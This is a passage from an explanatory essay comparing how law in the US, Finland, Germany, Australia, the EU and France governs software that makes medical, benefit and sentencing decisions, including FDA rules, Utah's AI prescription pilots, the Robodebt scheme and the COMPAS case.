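The cancer drug examples show how narrow some of these distinctions are. In 2022, software that identified a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy was a device. In a new example in the 2026 guidance, software uses the same two facts to show the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which a drug is approved. This software is exempt if the doctor can review the basis for that conclusion.

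The FDA still warns about automation bias, now under the fourth criterion. It cites only one study on the subject, from 2004, and doesn't explain why it is less concerned about a single answer than it was in 2022. It also didn't ask for public comment before making the change. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they also see possible risks to patients if nobody has properly validated a risk score.

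### IDx-DR, a device that works without a clinician

Software that fails the four criteria can still be allowed to make decisions without a clinician. Automated defibrillators have long decided whether to give a shock, and the pacemaker in the Italian tender case responded to premature beats without a doctor. Diagnosis without a clinician came later, in April 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to give a screening result that no clinician has to interpret.

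IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in 12 months.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues ran the trial at ten primary care sites in the United States. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training. For comparison, an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

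The researchers could analyse the results of 819 patients. According to the reading centre, 198 of them had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of these, a sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a test detects) of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. After correcting for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both were above their preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

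The two kinds of error have different consequences. The software referred 65 healthy patients to a specialist, who would have found nothing serious. Of the 581 patients it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had the disease. Its instructions to them were to come back in a year, and in normal use nobody would have looked at their photographs. Using the software may still be better than the alternative, since many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all.

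IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. The FDA has since cleared other autonomous systems for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Most of the more than one thousand AI devices it has authorised instead give a clinician something to interpret. Whether a device may work alone depends on the use its maker sought authorisation for and the evidence for that use.

### Changing a device after authorisation

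In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use, and "adaptive" if it changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. A language model that never changes but chooses its words partly by chance is neither, because it can give different results for the same input. A hand-written table that never changes is locked, so the term doesn't imply a learned model.

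A locked model can become less accurate when clinics buy new cameras or start seeing different patients. Normally the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before making a significant change. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

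Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, the methods the manufacturer will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. The second is the most demanding because the manufacturer has to commit in advance to how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update.

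Suppose the maker of a retinal classifier plans to retrain it for two new cameras. The plan might allow the maker to release a new version only if it reaches at least 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity on 1,000 patients whose images weren't used for training. If a version scores 88% and 86%, the maker can release it to clinics without asking the FDA again. If the next version scores 91% and 80%, the maker can't release it because its specificity is too low, even though it finds more disease. The maker also can't use this plan to add glaucoma detection.

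The FDA approves the limits and the test without examining the new weights. The guidance covers updates that software installs automatically as well as those that people release, so a device could in principle revise itself. The French constitutional court might object that nobody approved the particular rule a patient was judged by. The FDA is mainly concerned with how well the device performs, and a good test may be better evidence of that than an official's signature on weights the official can't interpret.

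### Acts that only a professional may perform

The law requires a human to make some medical decisions, however well the software performs. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram in the United States. The physician needs a licence and special training, must have read 240 mammograms within six months to qualify, and must then read at least 960 every two years.

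Software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists since the late 1990s, but federal law requires a physician to interpret the images. A clinic would still need one even if a company showed that its program finds more cancers than any radiologist. The FDA lets software screen retinas alone, but it also enforces the mammography law, so it can't allow the same for breasts unless that law changes. The difference comes from the law's history rather than from the images, since Congress wrote it to deal with poor work at clinics, decades before a program could plausibly read mammograms alone.

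California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers' decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care for reasons of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

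The law covers AI, algorithms and other software tools alike. Software may not refuse a scan for back pain, whether it applies an insurer's written rule against scans in the first six weeks or uses a learned model that predicts the scan won't help. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can let software approve a scan, much as Sundsvall's program could safely grant a bus pass but not refuse one.

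The part about the patient's history responds to a real problem. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off batches of refusals prepared by a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The program only compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A law that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed the practice. California requires the reviewer to consider the individual case, though outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the reviewer did so.

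### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah has started to loosen one of these professional monopolies. A state office can suspend state rules for one to three years for a company that wants to test an AI product. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first such agreement for prescriptions, which lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew them for chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

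The program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the program is not allowed to handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After that, they will check only random samples.

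Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is less impressive than it seems, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

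In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not renew the prescription. Physicians thought it was too cautious in almost a third of these, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did.

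In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They had learned of the program only after it was running. The state defended the agreement in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and later set up a working group with the board.

In October a second company, Nolla Health, went further and began to issue first prescriptions, for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose among preapproved topical treatments. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. Its freedom grows in three stages:

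| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a weekly sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which would end it at the 600th. On either count, the physician stops making the decisions after the first 100 patients and supervises instead. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Trying this with a cream for mild acne is fairly safe, since a daily review can catch most mistakes before they do much harm. The pilot would be a poor model for a drug that can injure someone with the first dose.

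In Doctronic's later phases, the AI will decide independently, but the prescription will still list a Doctronic physician as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). The name lets a pharmacist know whom to call, and perhaps a patient whom to sue, but it isn't evidence that anyone looked at the case.

Utah can suspend its own rules but not the FDA's. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The decision-support exemption is unlikely to help either company, because both programs serve patients rather than clinicians, and Nolla's also analyses images. The FDA could still choose not to enforce the device rules. Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

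## Benefits: which claims may be decided without an official

If a law grants a pension to everyone over 65 who has lived in the country for ten years, an official only has to check facts to decide a claim. Deciding a claim for "reasonable" moving costs requires discretion. Several countries let software decide the first kind of claim but not the second. Finland also requires that people write the software's rules, so its law separates rule-based software from learned models unusually clearly.

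### Finland's section 53e

Finnish authorities automated decisions long before a general law allowed it. Vainio and Helin (2023), two ministry officials, describe the legal objections in their briefing *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*. The Parliamentary Ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration's automation lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the Chancellor of Justice found the same in 2021 about automation at Kela, the national benefits agency. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had also found that four bills didn't define precisely enough which decisions software could make.

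Parliament responded by adding a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 May 2023. Under section 53e, in Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), an authority may let software decide a case if two conditions hold:

1. Nothing in the case requires case-by-case consideration, or an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do.
2. The decision rests on processing rules that the authority drew up on the basis of the applicable law and prior consideration. A processing rule is one that a natural person wrote in advance to steer the software.

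The person must also be able to ask the authority for a free review of the whole decision, and software may not decide that request. The authority need not offer this review if the software grants what the person asked for and nobody else is affected. The authority must disclose in every automated decision that software made it.

These conditions apply only when no person checks and approves the decision. The Finnish Government's bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), explains that the person has to review the decision's content and check whether it is correct, not just click "approve". If software drafts a decision but an official actually makes it, section 53e doesn't apply. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, describes some of its own automation this way.

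Kela's introduction to its AI register says that it uses AI "when making decisions on benefits", but its page on automated decisions rules out machine learning. The AI probably only assists a person who decides, in which case both statements are true.

### Which cases need no consideration

Under the bill, an authority has to look for "type cases", which recur with essentially the same features and which it thinks it should always decide by the same rule. These are easy to find when the statute is unambiguous. But the Finnish Government also allows them under vague statutes, such as the one on traffic insurance, if the authority has a settled practice of deciding certain cases in the same way. An authority may also choose a threshold, such as an income above which a condition is always met. Korsholm similarly set the risk value at which a road is too dangerous for a seven-year-old.

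If only one part of a case needs judgement, an official can do that part and leave the rest to software. In the bill's example, a taxpayer claims a deduction and gives reasons for it. A tax official assesses the reasons and enters the result, and the program makes the final decision from that result and the other facts. The decision still counts as automated even though a person did the hardest part, but it would not if the official had done all the legal reasoning.

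The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) shows how an agency applies this. The centre serves Finland's employment offices, and its software issues the statements on jobseekers that the bodies paying unemployment benefit rely on. If the centre invites a jobseeker to comment before the decision and they reply in their own words, an official has to read the reply. This rule is sensible because a jobseeker is most likely to mention an unforeseen fact in a free-text comment.

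The Finnish Centre for Pensions is more cautious than the law requires. Its software issues certificates showing that Finnish social security covers someone working abroad, but staff make every negative decision. Section 53e does not distinguish approvals from refusals, and either can follow just as easily from a fixed rule.

Kela automates some unfavourable decisions, but says it does so only when the issues are "completely indisputable", as when a register shows that a recipient has died. It also ended students' housing allowance automatically after the law changed on 1 August 2025, and it manually checks a random sample of these decisions, according to Kela's *Opiskelijan asumistuen automaattinen lakkauttaminen 1.8.2025 voimaan tulleen lainmuutoksen nojalla* (2025).

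One entry on Kela's list is harder to accept as indisputable. The agency automatically cancels student aid if the student doesn't answer a request for information about their academic progress. The lack of an answer is indisputable, but the student may have been in hospital or may have passed every exam. Although the rule is clear enough to program and may well be lawful, it makes the student's protection depend on noticing the cancellation and asking a person to review it.

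### Why Finnish authorities don't let learned models decide

Section 53e doesn't mention AI, but the Finnish Government explains in the bill that the section excludes techniques based on probabilities instead of rules, "so-called learning AI techniques", because an authority must be able to describe the decision as a processing rule. Vainio and Helin reach the same conclusion from the other condition, that a case needs no individual consideration. An authority first identifies such cases and then writes rules for them, which in practice excludes learned models.

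The agencies have followed this reading. The KEHA Centre uses only "rules-based logic", and Traficom, the transport agency, does not use learning AI for automated decisions. Kela also excludes logical rules derived from machine learning or from statistical or scientific modelling.

Finland is stricter than France, where a locked model that officials have approved and can explain could probably decide claims alone. Finnish law would not allow this, because such a model is not a set of processing rules.

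The fitted school-bus formula is a borderline case. Suppose a Finnish official takes the cut-off from the formula and writes "grant transport at 2.8 km or more" in the municipality's documentation. The software then follows a rule that a person wrote down in advance. The official could add that the number summarises the municipality's settled practice, which the bill allows as a source of rules.

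This would probably fail. The bill refers to practice in which an authority *always* decides cases with certain features the same way, but the formula only finds the distance at which officials said yes about half the time. The authority also needs an acceptable legal reason for each rule, and a curve crossing one half at 2.8 km is not one. An authority could reasonably use a learned model to search old files for cases that officials always decided alike, if a lawyer then checked and justified each proposed rule, although Kela's own policy might rule out even that.

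The exclusion may not last. In its programme, the Finnish government promises automated decisions made with the help of AI. The Ministry of Justice's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) set up a study, running until the end of 2027, of the legal conditions for using AI in administrative procedure. The ministry confirmed that current law allows rule-based automation, and that in practice people have read it as excluding AI systems that work more or less autonomously. It also noted that an earlier project had found little concrete demand from authorities to use AI in decisions.

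### Germany's two standards

Germany's general rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which has applied since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. The section, as worded in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over the outcome, as when an authority "may" grant something. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of judgement in deciding whether a vague legal term fits the facts, for example whether a candidate is "suitable" for a post.

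The rule for social benefits is looser. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, as quoted by Fehmel, a German professor of social policy, allows a fully automated decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The section requires no separate permission, and its wording doesn't exclude discretionary decisions.

Suppose a benefits office has discretion to let people repay a debt in instalments, and it grants almost every request for six monthly payments. Under section 35a, software could not grant such a request, because the decision is discretionary. Under section 31a, it arguably could, unless something in the request gave reason for an official to handle it. An automated refusal would be much harder to justify, because people facing refusal usually have circumstances that an official should examine.

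The second sentence of section 31a limits the risk by requiring an authority that uses automatic decisions to take account of relevant facts that the person has provided and that the automatic procedure would not pick up. This resembles the KEHA Centre's treatment of comments in a jobseeker's own words. Another provision in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X* requires authorities to consider all circumstances relevant to the individual case, including those in the person's favour.

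But people may not always get the chance to supply such facts. An authority must normally hear someone before interfering with their rights, but section 24 lets it skip the hearing when adjusting an income-related benefit to changed circumstances. It could therefore reduce a payment because of a wrong income figure that the recipient has not yet seen.

Neither German section distinguishes written rules from learned models. A learned model would still be a poor choice for decisions under section 35a, because they involve no discretion or margin of judgement and so have only one correct result in law. If a model decided 98% of 10,000 claims correctly, the authority would issue 200 unlawful decisions that a correct written rule would avoid.

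### A computer's decision in Australia, a civil servant's in the United States

In Australia, by contrast, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for a computer program to make any decision that the Secretary may or must make under social security law. The program's decision then counts as the Secretary's own. The section doesn't exclude discretionary decisions or mention who wrote the program's rules.

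Without such a provision, a computer's output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had made up their mind to waive the interest. Section 6A avoids this problem by attributing the decision to an official, even if that official knew nothing about the case. This makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't make an unlawful decision lawful.

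In the United States, people must decide who gets food assistance under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the states run and the federal government funds. Federal law requires the state staff who certify households as eligible to be public employees under a merit system, hired and promoted for ability rather than political connections. Most of the eligibility test is arithmetic on income and household size, which software could do. The requirement applies anyway, because Congress was concerned with who administers public benefits, not with how software works.

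Under a January 2024 memorandum from the federal Food and Nutrition Service, states may automate supporting work, such as copying data between systems, but merit staff remain responsible for deciding eligibility. Before relying on the memorandum, a state should check that no later guidance has replaced it. White House memorandum M-25-21 and its definition of AI bind federal agencies, not the state offices that handle SNAP claims.

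States can renew the same family's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, automatically from existing data, without a caseworker. Both decisions depend largely on household income. As with mammograms, the difference comes from the history of the two laws.

| Law | When software may decide alone | Does it matter who wrote the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, section 53e | No case-by-case consideration remains, and a person drew up the processing rules | Yes |
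| Germany, section 35a | Another provision permits it, and there is no discretion or margin of judgement | No |
| Germany, section 31a | Nothing in the case calls for an official | No |
| Australia, section 6A | The Secretary has arranged for it | No |
| US, SNAP | Never for eligibility | No |

### What the AI Act adds

European authorities also have to consider point 5(a) of Annex III to the AI Act. It covers AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It therefore covers systems that calculate overpayments as well as those that assess new claims. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, both are covered even if a caseworker makes every decision.

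Finnish software that section 53e allows to decide alone follows rules that people wrote, so it will usually fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and the Act won't require human oversight of it. A learned model that only advises a Finnish official on eligibility is probably high-risk under the Act, even though the official must already make the decision. Someone who has lost a benefit may care more about the software that decides alone. Finland has its own safeguards for that software, but a country without them could automate benefit decisions by written rules, and the Act would not require human oversight.

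### Robodebt

Exempting rule-based software from these laws assumes that written rules are safe enough to run without a person. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known evidence against that assumption. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and went nationwide in 2016. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits, and its central calculation was simple division.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held an annual figure. The program compared the two, and if they differed, the department asked the person to explain, sometimes about jobs they had held five or more years earlier. If the person didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the program divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit from that average. It treated the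 difference between the recalculated benefit and what the person had been paid as a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. The annual income is A$13,000, so averaging gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. As an illustration (the real scale was more complicated), let people earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and let every further dollar reduce the payment by 50 cents. For earnings *y*, the reduction is:

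$$r(y) = 0.5 \times \max(0,\ y - 150)$$

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct reduction | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit paid | A$175 |

The program calculates that the person received A$175 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$2,275. But the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The department also added a 10% recovery fee to many debts, which would be another A$227.50 here.

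Averaging doesn't always produce a debt. If the same person had stayed on a benefit of A$550 all year and reported the A$1,000 each time, the correct reduction would have been A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525. Averaging gives a reduction of A$175 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$4,550, which is A$975 too low. The large false debts came mainly from people who had worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest. Unemployment benefit exists largely for people in that position, so the error was bound to be common.

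### The courts and the Royal Commission

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes, so human review helped the person who had asked for it without correcting the rule.

The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income. It began refunding the money in 2020. In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement under which the government paid a further A$112 million, including legal costs. He found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

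A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, who led it, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Families told her about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debts. Holmes found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention that the law would need to change.

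The class action's lawyers reopened the case because of the evidence that officials had known of the problem. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations, a clear route to review, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. She also wanted a body to monitor and audit these systems. The government accepted nearly all her recommendations, at least in principle, and consulted on a framework in late 2024. In October 2024, a new tribunal replaced the old one and the Administrative Review Council was revived. The tribunal can refer problems that affect many cases to the council, which gives a ruling like Carney's a better chance of reaching someone who can change the rule.

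Since December 2020, payroll data from employers has helped fill in recipients' income reports, so the department has less need to guess their income. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies if computer programs use personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people. This duty applies to both rule-based software and learned models.

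### Checking a rule before using it

Someone who trusts rule-based software might reply that the fault lay in an unlawful rule, not in automation, since the program did what people had programmed it to do. An official with a calculator would also have arrived at A$2,275, and officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt.

The reply is correct about the cause of the error, but it also implies that a rule can be unsafe even when people wrote it. It leaves out how automation changed the scale of the reviews and who had to find the evidence. Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, and its staff could ask employers for the missing payslips. Under Robodebt, it sent as many as 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the payslips themselves. Fehmel similarly argues that bias moves from the individual decision to the programming stage and can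 then spread to every case the program handles.

Finland's law offers some protection against this. According to Vainio and Helin, the authority must document its processing rules in ordinary language clearly enough to show that they are lawful. A named person or body must check and approve the documents. For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules decided a given case. It must also monitor the results, correct errors without delay and publish a decision to deploy the system.

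However, the testing that Finland requires before deployment would not have caught Robodebt. It checks that the program matches the approved documentation, and a program that divides annual income by 26 would pass if the documentation specified that calculation. Catching such an error depends on the person who approves the documentation. Australian lawyers saw the problem in time, but their warning didn't stop the scheme. A Finnish approver at least has to approve the rule by name and bears official liability for it, which makes a warning harder to ignore.

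Publishing the deployment decision is of limited help. The KEHA Centre says in its decision that its processing rules are lawful, tested and non-discriminatory, but it only lists the rules as a supporting document. A reader would need the rules themselves to notice a mistake like averaging.

An authority should therefore test the rule's results as well as checking the rule against its documentation. A debt program, for example, should find that anyone who reported every fortnight's income correctly owes nothing. A tester can invent a few claimants to check this, and the averaging rule fails on one who works for half the year. The authority can then run several hundred old cases for which it still has the payslips through the program, and have officials examine every difference between the program's results and what the payslips show. The same tests would work if a language model had turned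 the benefit law into code, because they compare the program's results with what claimants owe.

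## Sentencing: guidelines, risk scores and the judge

A judge sentencing a robber usually has far more discretion than an official deciding a benefit claim. The judge has to weigh the harm done, the robber's record and the chances of reform, and two judges may reach very different results. Governments have tried to make sentences more consistent with tables, risk scores and, more recently, software that suggests a sentence. The legal treatment of these tools usually depends on how far they bind the judge, and seldom on whether people set the numbers themselves or derived them from data.

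### The federal sentencing table

American federal judges have used sentencing guidelines since 1987. The US Sentencing Commission, which Congress created to write them, gives each crime an offence level. Robbery starts at 20. The judge adds 2 levels if the robber took a bank's money and 5 if he brandished a gun, and usually subtracts 3 if he promptly admits his guilt. With all three adjustments, the level is 24.

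The judge then adds up points for earlier sentences. A two-year prison sentence counts for 3 points and a 90-day one for 2, and a total of 5 puts the robber in criminal history category III. The full table has 43 levels and six categories. This part of it gives the ranges in months:

| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33–41 | 41–51 | 70–87 |
| 24 | 51–63 | 63–78 | 100–125 |
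| 27 | 70–87 | 87–108 | 130–162 |

The robber's range is therefore 63 to 78 months. A short program could look this up, but somebody first has to decide whether he had a gun.

The Commission studied about 10,000 past cases and used the typical sentences as a starting point for the table, then changed the numbers where it or Congress wanted something different. The table is rule-based because people wrote it, but some of its numbers have much the same origin as the fitted cut-off for the school bus.

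### What the Supreme Court decided in Booker

Until 2005, a federal judge had to sentence within the guideline range except in limited circumstances. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *United States v. Booker*. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute, after hearing evidence that he had 92.5 grams. For that amount and his criminal record, the range was 210 to 262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years.

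The Court held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. If a fact other than an earlier conviction raises the maximum sentence the law allows, the defendant must admit it or the prosecution must prove it to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Because the guidelines were binding, the judge's own findings had raised Booker's maximum. To remedy this, a different majority of the justices struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding.

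In *Booker*, the Court could have kept the table binding and had juries find the extra facts, as Kansas already did under its own guidelines. If a jury had found every relevant fact, a program could have looked up a binding range without raising the problem in *Booker*. The Court did not rule on automation or hold that a sentence needs a judge's discretion.

The table still strongly influences sentences. Judges must calculate the range correctly and consider it before they depart from it, and an appeal court may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. The origin of the numbers has occasionally mattered. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court let a judge depart from the crack cocaine ranges because he disagreed with the policy behind them. It noted that the Commission had not followed its usual practice of basing ranges on data and experience. As in credit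 scoring under Regulation B, numbers had more authority when they were based on data.

### The COMPAS scores of Eric Loomis

The guidelines produce a sentence, while a risk score estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The leading American case on these scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

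The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. It compares the defendant with data on other offenders, so its scores describe a group more than a person. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence.

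Loomis scored high on all three. In the same report, the department warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process in three ways. Northpointe treated its weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't check the scores' accuracy. The scores were based on group data, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. And COMPAS took his sex into account.

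The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because Loomis could have corrected the number of arrests but couldn't argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight without knowing the weight. On group data, the court thought a score could help a judge reach an individual sentence if the judge considered it with other factors. On sex, it accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both.

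### Limits and warnings

The court allowed judges to use COMPAS as one factor when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or set the conditions of probation. It may not be the "determinative factor" in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

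Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must now warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
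- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected the warnings to change with the evidence, for example if someone validated COMPAS in Wisconsin. Several of the warnings make sense only for a tool built on data. But the court's reasoning doesn't limit the rule that the score must not determine the sentence to learned models, and the rule would apply equally well to a table of points drawn up by a committee.

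Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. She wanted judges who use such a tool to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least show when a judge did not understand the score.

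### Can anyone check that a score was not determinative?

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to make the rule more precise in a separate opinion. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it along with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, as a deliberately crude example shows. Suppose a judge assigns points to each concern about a defendant and refuses probation if the total reaches 10.

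| Defendant | Offence | Record | High risk score | Total | Total without the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

The judge refuses probation to both. The judge gives the score the same weight in each case, but only B would have got probation without it. Any judge who gives the score some weight will eventually sentence a defendant like B, for whom the score changes the outcome.

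If "not determinative" means that the result must be the same without the score, the judge has to ignore the score in B's case, and it makes no difference in A's. The score could then never change a decision, so there would be little point in providing it. If the phrase means only that the score must not be the sole reason, B's sentence is lawful because the offence and the record also count against him, even though he would not be in prison without the score.

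The court seems to have used the first meaning when it upheld Loomis's sentence. It relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge said this at a hearing on whether to resentence Loomis, when a different answer would have put the sentence at risk. Nobody could test his statement, and people don't always know what influenced them.

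The permitted and forbidden uses also overlap. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, but may not use it to determine whether that person goes to prison, and for many defendants these are the same question. In *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica article reposted by Urban Milwaukee, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

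A court could get better evidence of a score's influence by having the judge write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, then record and explain any change. Experiments with judges can estimate how much scores affect sentences on average, but they can't establish whether a particular defendant went to prison because of a score.

### The French ban and Article 11

French law has restricted automated assessments in court since 1978, long before COMPAS. When a court decision involves assessing a person's behaviour, the country's data protection act forbids basing it on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. Article 95 of the act forbids basing other significant decisions in criminal matters *solely* on automated evaluation of a person. The rule for courts doesn't include the word "solely", so having a judge make the final decision isn't enough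 to satisfy it.

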